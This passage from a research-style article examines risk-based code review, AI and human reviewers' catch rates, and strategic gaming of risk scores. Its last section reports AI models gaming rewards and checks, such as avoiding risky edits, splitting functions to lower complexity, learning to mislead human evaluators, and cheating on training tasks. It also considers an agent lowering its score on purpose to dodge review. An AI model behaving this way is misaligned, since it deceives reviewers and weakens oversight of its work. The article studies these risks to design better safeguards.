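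The trial measured review behaviour but not incidents. The fall in risk scores doesn't show whether incidents also fell, because a model produces the scores. An author might lower a score by removing a dangerous edit or by making the change look more like safe ones, and the change's title and test plan also affect it. Paraspatki and colleagues interpret the abandoned changes as a sign of caution, which is plausible, but some authors may have dropped useful work or resubmitted it in another form.

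In a later two-week trial, Meta applied the new process to 5,372 changes in the riskiest 2.5%. It chose the extra reviewer with the old method for half of the changes and with a new method for the other half. The new method put more weight on how much people had contributed to earlier reviews. The reviewers it chose left 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes, and active reading time rose by 10.79%. But the number of changes that ended below the risk threshold did not differ significantly. The improvement in the first trial may therefore have come more from authors responding to the warning than from the extra reviewer, although the second trial was only a third as large and could have missed a modest effect.

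Incidents are so rare that a benefit would have been hard to detect in a trial of this size. In the 2023 test data, about 0.9% of changes in the riskiest 5% caused an incident. At that rate, each group in the first trial would have had roughly 70 incidents. If the new process prevented a fifth of them, its group would have had about 55, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction that large, Meta would need about 80,000 changes, which it could collect in around 25 weeks at the pace of the first trial.

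### Landing changes without human review

Meta's most ambitious use of the score is RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which lets some changes land without human review. It first identifies who or what wrote a change, because the requirements depend on the author.

Some changes come from scripts that always make the same kind of edit, such as renaming a function. Meta reviews the script once and then accepts its changes without scoring them or having AI read each one. Other bulk edits come from tools that use a language model. Their output can vary, so every change needs its own checks.

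RACER is an AI agent that handles routine tasks such as deleting unused code, fixing style problems and moving code to a new framework. Each type of task has a runbook, which is a prepared prompt with instructions and constraints. At the time of the study, RACER landed about 3,000 changes a week, and 59% needed no human revisions.

| | Scripted edits | AI-written bulk edits | RACER tasks | Human authors |
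|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in advance | The script | The tool's configuration | The runbook | Author's role or experience, and on-call arrangements |
| 60-day record required | No | No | Yes | No |
| Usual limit on risk score | None | Safest 20% | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Safest 5% |
| AI reads each change | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily limit | No | No | Yes | No |

Groups within Meta can set their own limits. One group effectively ignores the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer, so Meta's overall results do not always depend on defect prediction.

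A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days, has low rates of reverts and human rejections, and has landed a minimum number of changes. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently if people have reverted one's work. Meta also caps the number of changes each runbook can make a day, with caps ranging from 10 to 2,000, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code.

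Keeping a record for each type of task resembles the track record proposed earlier as a replacement for author experience. But an incident-free record is weak evidence of low risk unless it contains many changes. If a runbook has landed n changes with no incidents, its true incident rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. After 1,000 changes that is 0.3%, still above the average of 0.17% in Meta's 2023 data. Reverts are more common than incidents, so the revert rate becomes informative after fewer changes. The record also may not reflect the current agent if Meta upgraded the underlying model during the 60 days.

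A change that meets the requirements for its author then goes through several layers, and has to pass them all:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting controls, and changes that require special approval. Human-authored changes also have to pass automated tests and must not contain certain phrases or touch certain files.
2. The risk score has to be within the limit for that source and group.
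3. A language model reads the change and sorts each edit into categories. Removing unused code, adding log messages, formatting and editing comments count as safe. A logic error, security hole, performance problem or major restructuring sends the change to a person. The model has to report confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. An automated change that passes waits for a set time before landing, so a person can still reject it.

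A change written by a person can land at once but still needs human review afterwards, unless it meets stricter criteria. A reviewer can still find a defect after the change lands, but the defect may already have caused harm.

### Why RADAR's safety record is hard to interpret

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. But RADAR is designed to select the changes least likely to cause trouble, so the differences aren't evidence that it reviews code better than people do.

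Selecting changes by risk score could alone explain much of the difference in incidents. In the 2023 test, the safer half of changes caused 11.5% of incidents and the riskier half caused 88.5%. The safer half therefore had about one-eighth the incident rate of the riskier half, although both went through the same process. RADAR's other filters would need to reduce risk by a further factor of about six to reach one-fiftieth, which is plausible because they exclude sensitive code and favour edits to comments, formatting and unused code. The difference in reverts may be smaller because Meta trained the score to predict incidents, so it is less effective at avoiding changes that people revert for other reasons.

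The revert and incident rates may also be too low, because they are shares of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it did not land. Some of these presumably landed after a person reviewed them, but others may never have landed. In the extreme case where none did, both rates would be 1.6 times as high among landed changes. The revert rate would then be about half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate about one-thirtieth.

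The number of incidents caused by changes that RADAR landed is more informative than the comparison, because human reviewers could not have prevented more than that number. Meta doesn't publish it, but one-fiftieth of the 0.17% rate from 2023 would be about 11 incidents among 331,720 changes. Experts at Meta examined the actual incidents and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That judgement is hard to make fairly in hindsight, and the company had an interest in the answer, but even if the experts were wrong about several incidents, reviewers would have prevented only a few.

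Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each such change and would catch half of the defects that cause incidents. Under the formula for the return on review, with an incident rate of 0.0034%, the average incident would have to take up more than about 4,900 hours of work for review to save time overall. A major outage at Meta might take up that much, but the threshold applies to the average incident.

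This argument applies only to the kinds of changes that RADAR already lands, and only to incidents. Defects can also slow a service, make code harder to maintain or leave an undiscovered security hole. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that developers can fix a fault without recording an incident. Meta has extensive tests and releases changes gradually, so a company with weaker safeguards could see more incidents from the same changes. Measuring what human review adds would require randomly sending some qualifying changes to reviewers.

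The results also don't separate scripted, AI-written and human-written changes. At 3,000 changes a week, RACER would need more than two years to land 331,720, so much of the total probably came from other sources. If most were scripted edits, which skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer, the safety record would be weak evidence about using risk scores on an agent's work.

The study also doesn't show that Meta can safely relax the threshold. Meta raised the limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not get worse, but they report revert and incident rates only for the whole rollout, not separately for before and after the change. The overall rates could therefore hide a rise in incidents after Meta raised the limit.

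The paper also says that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took either 330% longer or 3.3 times as long. If RADAR's median were 10 hours, the median for human-reviewed changes would be 43 hours in the first case and 33 in the second, so the reduction would be 77% or 70%. The paper doesn't give the times, so we can't tell which is right. It also reports a 35% reduction in the time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review.

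Selection affects these comparisons too. A change that deletes unused code would probably get through human review faster than a new feature. Removing the wait for a reviewer almost certainly saves time, but how much is uncertain.

### Prime Video's plan to flag changes

Prime Video wants to use risk scores to avoid freezing all changes during live events such as football matches. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* proposes flagging the few risky changes for human review and letting the rest go ahead. An engineer would decide whether a flagged change could be deployed.

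The researchers left project history and author information out of the predictor because they wanted to protect developers' privacy and to score changes in new services, which have little history. They used 28 measures of the code and the change, such as complexity, nesting depth, number of lines and style violations. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, calculated many of these, and a gradient boosting model turned the measures into a score. Using a language model meant they didn't have to maintain separate measuring tools for Java, Kotlin and TypeScript.

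The test data contained 2,980 changes, of which 149 had caused incidents according to Amazon's own investigations. The model flagged about 127 changes, of which 117 had caused incidents, a precision of 0.926. It missed the other 32 changes that had caused incidents, so its recall was 0.788. The incident rate was 1.1% among unflagged changes, compared with 5% overall.

When the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 six examples and asked it to classify changes directly, its recall (0.779) was almost the same as that of the model trained on the company's incidents. But its precision was lower, at 0.157, so it would have flagged about 740 changes to find roughly the same number of risky ones.

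Size alone predicted defects poorly, with an F1 score of 0.565, while measures of the code's structure alone reached 0.809. This is good news for teams whose agents write long but simple changes, though the study did not test agent-written code separately. According to the paper, its measures still apply to AI-generated code, but they may relate to defects differently there.

These results look much better than Meta's, where flagging 5% of changes caught 26% of incidents, but the test was probably easier. The researchers split the changes into training and test sets at random instead of by date, which can make a model look more accurate than it would be in use. The risky changes also came from the 40 software packages with the most reviews linked to incidents. If many of the safe changes came from other packages, the model could do well partly by identifying which package a change came from.

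Logistic regression reached an F1 score of 0.145 on the same data, while gradient boosting reached 0.846. The large gap is another reason for caution, because more complex models only modestly outperformed logistic regression in the earlier comparisons. The risky changes may share features that only a flexible model can pick up, or the gradient boosting model may have overfit this small dataset.

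Prime Video had not deployed the system when the study appeared. The researchers plan to run it during live events without acting on its scores, then compare its predictions with what happens. If that goes well, they will run a randomised trial to measure the effect on operations.

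## How often review catches code that looks right and is wrong

Prime Video's plan and the extra reviews at Google and Meta rely on a reviewer who can see what is wrong with a risky change. That can be very hard when code is subtly wrong, meaning it runs and passes its tests but does the wrong thing in some case. For example, the discount code with `total > 100` passes tests on orders of $50 and $150 and fails only for an order of exactly $100.

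Coding agents produce a fair amount of code that looks right and is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for these agents, consists of real GitHub issues, each with tests that an agent's patch (its proposed fix) must pass. Other researchers later wrote stricter tests for the same issues. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that of 14,446 patches that passed the original tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed the stricter ones. The true share of wrong patches is probably lower, because some of the stricter tests check for requirements that weren't in the issue.

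### Defects that agents don't foresee

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents avoid defects that nobody has pointed out. Its benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first pull request achieved its purpose but introduced a defect, which the second fixed.

In one example, reviewers approved a change to how the testing tool Pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's installed packages. The new check looked for a standard marker file, but the package manager conda does not create that file. As a result, Pytest collected test files from conda users' installed packages, and the problem was discovered 23 days later.

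Each agent in the experiment received the task behind the first change, with no mention of the later defect. The researchers then ran two sets of tests on its work, one for the task itself and one taken from the later repair. They also gave five of the eleven models a description of the defect and asked them to fix it.

| Result | All eleven models | The five models |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 60.7% | 74.5% |
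| Solved the task without the later defect | 14.8% | 19.9% |
| Repaired the defect once it was described | – | 91.2% |

The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 24.5% of the tasks without the later defect. The five models could nearly always write the repair when they knew what to fix, so that step was rarely the difficulty.

All eleven models failed on one defect that takes a single line to fix. The task was to reorder two steps in a Python library so that a user-supplied function would run before a check instead of after it. Users often supplied a generator, which yields its values only once. In the new order, the library read the values twice and got nothing the second time. Storing the values in a tuple, a fixed list that a program can read repeatedly, solves the problem.

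These results don't show that agents make more mistakes than people. Every pair begins with a real change that contained the defect, so the original developers would score 0% on the same measure. About three-quarters of the agents' working solutions contained the later defect, but this selection also makes the tasks unusually easy to get wrong, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower.

The benchmark has some labelling errors too. For more than 90% of its pairs, SZZ was used to identify the first change, and language models then checked the result. A co-author who had not helped to build the benchmark examined a tenth of the pairs, confirmed 90.9% of those and found the rest debatable.

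In 129 of the 212 pairs, the defect silently produced a wrong result instead of an error. Agents solved 12.5% of these tasks without introducing the defect, compared with 18.5% of the tasks where the defect caused an error. The median time between the original change and its repair was 88 days, and the longest was more than three years. If a predictor's training labels were assigned after the usual 90 days, nearly half of these defective changes would have been labeled clean.

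### Whether a risk score would have flagged them

Patel and colleagues describe the defective changes but not clean ones from the same projects. Their figures are therefore not enough to calculate how well a predictor would have separated the two, so the last column of this table is inference.

| Input | Original changes in the benchmark | Would it have flagged them? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Median 99 lines, mean 367 | Probably the larger half |
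| Spread | Median 3 files and 8 separate edits | Some of them |
| Purpose | 112 bug fixes, 88 new features, 12 mixed | Only slightly |
| File history | Not reported | Possibly, if the files had needed many fixes |
| Author experience | Not reported | Unknown |

Size looks like the most useful input. In the small sample by Khosravani and Mockus, 24% of human commits added more than 100 lines, so the median change here would be larger than roughly three-quarters of them. That comparison overstates the usefulness of size, because a pull request can combine several commits. When SZZ traced a repair to several earlier changes, the researchers chose the one responsible for the most affected lines, which also favours large changes. Effort-aware methods, which divide risk by size, would rank many of these changes lower.

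The spread across files is less striking than it looks because each change had to include tests. A median of three files may often mean two ordinary files and a test file. Bug fixes made up 53% of the defective changes, compared with 42% of human commits in the projects where Khosravani and Mockus studied Claude Code. If the two sets of projects are similar, treating bug fixes as riskier would raise the scores of slightly more than half of the defective changes, but also those of many clean ones.

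File history might work better, but someone would have to calculate it from the projects' public records. Without it, the generator defect might be missed, because reordering two steps is a small edit that would rate as safe on any measure of size or spread.

Even a good score would barely distinguish a faulty change from a correct version of it. The median repair edited 15 lines in one file. If the original developer had included those lines, the change would have had nearly the same size, the same author and the same file history, and so nearly the same score.

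### How often people catch faults

The earlier examples used a 68% catch rate from one organisation's peer reviews, which is an average over easy and hard defects. Subtly wrong code has already passed its tests, so its remaining faults are probably harder to find than average, and reviewers probably catch fewer than 68% of them.

A reviewer's chance of noticing a defect also depends on where it is. Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files near the top of the list received more comments, even after they accounted for factors such as the number of added lines. They then switched the positions of the defective files in an experiment. Position made no difference for one type of defect, but the odds of finding the other type were 64% lower when its file came last. If reviewers caught half of such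 defects in the first file, they would catch about 26% in the last.

Popular review tools list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect whether anyone finds its faults. A tool that scores the risk of each file in a change could instead list the riskiest first, which would take no extra reading time. This would move other files down the list, so it only helps if the scores are better than alphabetical order at putting faulty files near the top.

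Comments are an imperfect measure of how well people review. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) distinguishes review activity from review effectiveness, meaning whether the review improves the software. For example, Meta's trial of extra reviewers recorded more and longer comments but did not measure how many faults reviewers missed.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment on people, which was by Singh and colleagues. 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code. Some revisions were correct and others were wrong. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and labelled its author as human or AI. Greater complexity made developers more likely to accept wrong revisions, but the author label had no statistically supported effect.

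Allocating review by risk may send reviewers to the changes they are least able to judge, because complexity is one of the measures that can raise a risk score. In the formula for the return on review, these changes would have a higher probability of a defect but a lower catch rate. If the probability doubled and the catch rate halved, the return would stay the same.

Less is known about the effect of a long review queue. Many developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Hurried reviewers presumably miss more, but a survey can't measure how much more.

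### Whether people review AI-written code differently

Developers say they are more careful with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 64.9% initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% who would block a human one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that the gap was largest for refactorings, which are supposed to leave the program's behavior unchanged. For refactorings that had passed automated tests, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI-generated revision than a human one, and 21 were more willing. The difference is probably exaggerated, because the question about AI always came second and was worded differently.

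Experiments have found smaller differences in what reviewers do. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python code. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. But their eyes moved between points in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure how many the participants found.

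Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A note that the code's author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, but the engineers rated identical code higher for quality, readability and security when it was attributed to a principal engineer instead of a junior one.

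That bias could matter when agents work under developers' names, because reviewers may give an agent's code the trust that a senior developer has earned. The study doesn't report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found. Commenting was optional at first, but some participants left no comments even on code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

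A persuasive explanation can also influence reviewers. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 students and 14 professionals pairs of AI-written security patches and had them choose one patch from each pair. All the patches passed the relevant tests. Apart from correctness, participants favoured patches that clearly explained the fix, preserved the program's functions and looked easy to install. When the researchers falsely attributed one patch in each pair to a person, some participants switched to it. A clear explanation is weak evidence that the code works, because an agent can also write one for a wrong patch.

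These experiments suggest that labelling code as AI-written won't, by itself, make people much better at finding its faults. They don't provide a catch rate that a team could use for subtly wrong code from current agents.

### How often AI reviewers catch faults

Catch rates are easier to measure for AI reviewers, because researchers can give the same model many changes whose faults they already know. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches passed the original tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct after stricter tests and a further check of every label. The reviewers could read the whole project, run the code and write their own tests.

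They ran each model at several effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches caught, low effort | Wrong patches caught, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% | 11% | $0.008 |

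Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. In the larger collection, 16.7% of Django patches that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. If Opus reviewed patches at high effort and that same share were wrong, 8.8% of those it accepted would still be wrong. This would roughly halve the error rate for 12 cents a patch, but important code would still need a human reviewer.

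The true catch rate may be higher. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a language model judged that the issue did not require the behaviour that the failing test checked, so accepting the patch could have been reasonable. Without those 32, Opus at high effort caught 15 of 23, or 65%. No person checked the model's judgements, and 23 patches are too few for a precise estimate.

A reviewer's comments can also be more useful than its verdict. The model described the defect in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch. At high effort, Haiku rejected 27 wrong patches and described the defect in 16 of the 28 it accepted. Someone who read both its verdicts and its comments could have caught as many as 43 of the 55 wrong patches.

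*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found lower catch rates with older models. It used 174 real bugs from open-source projects and gave the reviewer only the change and its description. GPT-5.2 found 27% of the bugs in a single pass and 33% when it reviewed again to look for bugs it had missed. GPT-5-mini found 18% and 28%.

The published rates imply that with a second pass, GPT-5.2 found ten more bugs across the 174 changes but also produced about 160 more useless comments. Only 3% to 5% of all the comments identified the known bug, but this understates how useful the reviewers were, because each change had only one known bug and many of the other comments were useful suggestions about something else. Another language model classified about 84% of the comments from GPT-5.2's single pass as useful.

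Reviewers can't spot some faults without specialist knowledge. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions and had AI models review each function five times. Claude found textbook mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step early, in every run. Of the five bugs that instead broke conventions in fields such as insurance and finance, it found three in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the fifth, where the function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known ones.

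The next experiment tested reviewers from four products on five bugs that depended more on specialist rules. The table shows how many of five runs found each bug.

| What the function did | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated an aircraft's reserve fuel | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Assigned gas deliveries to the correct day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Checked the order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
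| Checked a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculated an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function had the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft swapped. Claude approved it in all five runs and gave the swapped times as the official rule. When a rule is unfamiliar, the model can therefore confidently approve wrong code instead of warning that it is unsure.

These experiments are small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the idea that AI reviewers lack specialist knowledge, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary defects. Five runs on the same function also provide much less evidence than one run on each of five functions. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) reports that two review passes found planted defects in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 14 of 24 for one pass. The difference was significant when the attempts were treated as independent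 (p = 0.017), but they were three repetitions of each of eight cases, and the difference was not significant after correcting for this (p = 0.0625). A team that plants faults to measure its own reviewers should use many different faults instead of repeating a few.

### When the author and reviewer make the same mistakes

An AI model that reviews its own code may tend to miss the faults it introduced. If it has incorrectly learned that jets need 45 minutes of reserve fuel, it will probably write that number and later approve it. Two different models can also make the same mistake if neither learned the correct rule in training.

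Suppose an agent submits changes with 100 defects, and each AI reviewer catches 60% of them on average. If the reviewers' misses are independent, a second reviewer catches 60% of the defects the first one missed. But if 30 of the defects break a rule that none of the models has information about, each reviewer must catch an average of 60 of the other 70 to have the same catch rate.

| Number of AI reviewers | Escaped defects if misses are independent | Escaped defects with 30 in a shared blind spot |
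|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 40 |
| Two | 16 | 31 |
| Three | 6 | 30 |

Testing one reviewer can't show which of these two situations applies, because 40 defects escape in both. A second reviewer catches 24 of those defects in the first situation but fewer than nine in the second. After that, adding reviewers of the same kind catches almost no further defects.

In Shen and colleagues' data, different reviewers often missed the same wrong patches. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. They had 21 misses in common, compared with about 13 expected if their misses had been independent. Haiku caught 49% of all the wrong patches but only 19% of those that Opus missed.

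Some of this overlap may be legitimate agreement, since the stricter tests sometimes required more than the issue did. Some patches are also harder for any reviewer to judge. The comparison is between two reviewers, so it doesn't measure how often a reviewer shares the author's mistakes. Zietsman cites several related studies, but none that measured this directly.

Agents can find some of their own mistakes when told to look. Patel and colleagues asked agents to review and repair the work they had finished. Claude Opus 5 then solved 35.9% of the tasks without the later defect, up from 24.5%. But its repairs broke some working solutions, and the share of tasks it solved, with or without the defect, fell from 77.8% to 68.4%.

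Telling GPT-5.6 Sol at the start to consider cases that the task didn't mention worked better. The share of tasks it solved without the later defect rose from 18.4% to 31.6%, and its overall success rate fell by only two percentage points. The same instruction made Claude Sonnet 5 worse on both measures, so a team would have to test the instruction on its own agent.

These gains show that reviewers miss some errors because they don't look for them, and another review pass may catch those. Another pass may not help if the reviewer doesn't know the rule the code breaks. An AI reviewer from another company can help, as Gemini did with the fuel function, but all four products missed the rule about diagnosis codes. A human reviewer who had never worked with those codes would probably miss it too, while a specialist might see it at once.

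### When better tests are worth more than more reading

Reviewing a change with a high risk score can still be a poor use of time, because the benefit also depends on how likely reviewers are to catch an error. Suppose an agent rewrites a tax calculation. The change has a 20% chance of being wrong, and an error would create 50 hours of extra work, so the expected loss is 10 hours. None of the reviewers knows the tax rules well, so an hour of review would catch only 10% of errors. The review would save one hour on average, which is no more than the time it takes.

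The team could instead ask a tax specialist to spend two hours with a developer, writing down cases and the correct tax for each. If tests based on those cases would expose 70% of the errors, four hours of staff time would save seven hours. These numbers are invented, but the advantage comes from the tests exposing 70% of the errors when review catches only 10%, and the real difference could also be large whenever reviewers lack the knowledge to judge the code. Unlike a review, which covers one change, the tests would also check every later change to the calculation.

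A few tests may be enough if they cover the right cases. The repairs in Foresight-SWE came with a median of two tests that failed before the repair and passed after it. It is hard to know beforehand which tests to write, but people who use the software or know its rules, such as a Pytest user who works with conda, are more likely to think of them.

If an agent misunderstands a rule and then writes its own tests, the tests may repeat the mistake and pass. So in the discount example, someone who knows the shop's policy should specify the expected result, which is that an order of exactly $100 gets the discount. An agent can then turn that into a test.

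Even a short written rule can help an AI reviewer. In the first run of the experiment with industry conventions, Zietsman had left descriptions in the code that stated the correct rule. The reviewer could compare the code with these descriptions, so Zietsman removed them and repeated the experiment. Such descriptions are useful to a team that wants to find defects.

Zietsman argues for going further and writing an executable specification, a set of plain-language examples that a program can run as tests. These examples caught every planted bug, including those that all four AI products missed. But Zietsman wrote each one to expose a bug whose location was already known, whereas an ordinary specification would miss cases its writers didn't consider. A specification also wouldn't show whether code is needlessly complicated or badly organised, so reviewers would still have to look for those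 problems.

A team could find out whether more reading would help by asking the reviewer to predict the correct result for a few unusual inputs before running the code. A reviewer who can do that has something to compare the code with. If the reviewer can't, the team should find someone who can, or get the rule the code should follow in writing, before reviewing the change further. If neither is possible, the team can still limit the damage by releasing the change to a few users first or adding a switch that turns it off.

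## When the author can influence the score, and what random checks add

Defect prediction assumes that authors don't respond to the score. The developers in Kamei's projects didn't know that someone would later count the files in each change. Once a team uses scores to decide what gets reviewed, changes with low scores merge sooner. Anything that rewards quick merging then also rewards low scores, whether or not the code has fewer defects.

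### How scores can fail without any intent

Suppose a team tries two versions of an agent and keeps the one whose changes merge faster. Version A writes code that checks for unusual inputs, and its changes average 80 lines. Version B leaves out most of these checks, and its changes average 60. A predictor that treats short changes as safer gives B lower risk scores, so more of B's changes skip review and merge quickly. The team keeps B, which produces more defects, although nobody tried to fool the predictor.

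Ordinary merge decisions create similar pressure. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites a study by Destefanis and colleagues in which maintainers merged larger changes less often, whichever agent wrote them. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers accepted 83.8% of agent-authored changes and 91.0% of human ones, and most rejections were related to a change's size or circumstances, such as someone else having already done the work, rather than faulty code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter's characteristics were the main predictors of merging, and that agent-authored changes with more review activity were less likely to merge. An agent selected by how often its changes are merged could come to write short changes that attract few comments, without making fewer mistakes.

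Training can apply this pressure much faster. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the model editing less and less, and corrected the reward. Jackson and colleagues also mention models that learn to split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity measure. Prime Video's predictor uses complexity as an input, so the same behavior could lower its risk scores.

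Cursor sees an advantage in training on real users because they complain when the model cheats. But users typically respond to Composer within an hour, so a reward based on those responses can't penalise defects that take months to discover.

Training can also make wrong code harder for reviewers to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce output that people approve of. As an easy substitute for human approval, they rewarded a small model for programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. After the training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, although barely more were correct. The share of wrong programs they caught fell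 by 18.3 points. The model had learned to avoid the common errors that people look for, so the remaining errors were less obvious.

That model was tiny by current standards, but the problem persists. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, argues that any test or reviewer only approximates what people want, and that training a model against it widens the gap. The paper also reports that monitoring helps a lot. After the developers added checks on the quality of the training tasks and on the agent's behaviour, the share of tasks the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

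### Which inputs the author controls

A developer in a hurry or an attacker hiding a vulnerability could also lower a score on purpose. An AI agent could too, if it knew about the predictor and had a goal that review might obstruct. In *Investigating Adversarial Attacks in Software Analytics via Machine Learning Explainability*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2024) changed up to 86.6% of models' correct verdicts in defect prediction and two other tasks, without fixing any defects. Nam and colleagues found predictors that make little use of what an edit does, and these are probably especially easy to mislead.

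The inputs to a score differ in how much the author can influence them. The ratings in this table are judgements.

| Input | Author's control | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description, stated confidence | Almost complete, at no cost | Take the purpose from the assigned task |
| Tests submitted with the change | High | Add tests that someone else wrote |
| Size, spread, complexity, wording of the code | High, but the code still has to do its job | Score all changes from one task together |
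| Author's track record | Gradual, over many changes | Count defects from random checks instead of merges |
| History of the files | Low, unless the author can choose where to put the code | Include the history of the files that depend on them |
| Agent version, importance of the code | None, if the team's own system records them | Not needed |

A track record based on merges is a weak safeguard because past acceptance may lead to more acceptance. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow code. Projects accepted 37% of fixes from agents they had never seen, and 70% from agents that already had at least 20 changes merged there. Among Copilot's fixes that received no human comments, the merged and rejected ones had similar sizes and descriptions, but the merged ones came from projects that had accepted a larger share of earlier agent-authored changes (77% compared with 45%).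 Copilot may work better in those projects, but the maintainers may also have become less critical.

Dropping every input that the author controls would discard useful information, especially the size of the change. A team could instead calculate two scores, one from all the inputs and one from only those the author can't easily influence. If it used the higher score to decide whether a change can skip review, an edit to fragile billing code could no longer skip review because of a reassuring description. More changes would need review, so the team would have to adjust its threshold.

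### Designing a rule that expects a response

The theory of strategic classification deals with people who change their inputs to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds that children with more books at home do better. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books to improve their children's chances, even if nobody reads them.

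In their model, a player called Jury publishes a rule f that gives each input a result of 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A second player, Contestant, can change the input from x to y at a cost c(x, y), and receives

**f(y) − c(x, y)**

Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so it changes its input if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify the original input correctly, so it must anticipate this response.

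Suppose the school wants pupils who started with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. Parents will buy almost 40 books to get a child admitted. If the cut-off is 100 books, children who started with more than 60 get in. If the school raises it to 140, only children who started with more than 100 get in. The rule is accurate again, but parents of children who started with between 100 and 140 books now have to buy useless books.

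A team could do the same with risk scores. If authors can easily lower a score by four percentage points, and the team wants to exempt changes with a risk below 10%, it should exempt only changes that score below 6%. Honest authors whose changes score between 6% and 10% then wait for reviews they don't need. No cut-off is strict enough for inputs that take no effort to change, such as a description.

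Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that the rule can leak or outsiders can infer it from the decisions. An agent's developers could learn a lot about a predictor from thousands of its decisions.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the decision maker check inputs as well as choose the rule. Faking an input stops paying when

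**probability of detection × loss from detection ≥ gain from faking**

In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2, so faking saves 0.4. Detection turns a payoff of 1 into −1, a loss of 2. The break-even chance of detection is therefore 20%, where the expected loss equals the 0.4 saved. At 5% the expected loss is 0.1 and the applicant fakes, while at 40% it is 0.8 and the applicant earns the credential. The same input can therefore be safe or unsafe to use, depending on how often someone checks it. They also show that the best policy may tolerate some faking, because people who lose little from detection are hard to deter.

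For code, the probability of detection is the share of changes checked multiplied by the catch rate. Checking 5% of changes with a 50% catch rate gives 2.5%, so the loss from detection would have to be 40 times the gain to deter the agent. An agent doesn't pay fines, so the loss has to affect its training or its use, for example through a negative reward or by ending that version's exemption from review. Without such a consequence, checks still find defects but don't deter the agent.

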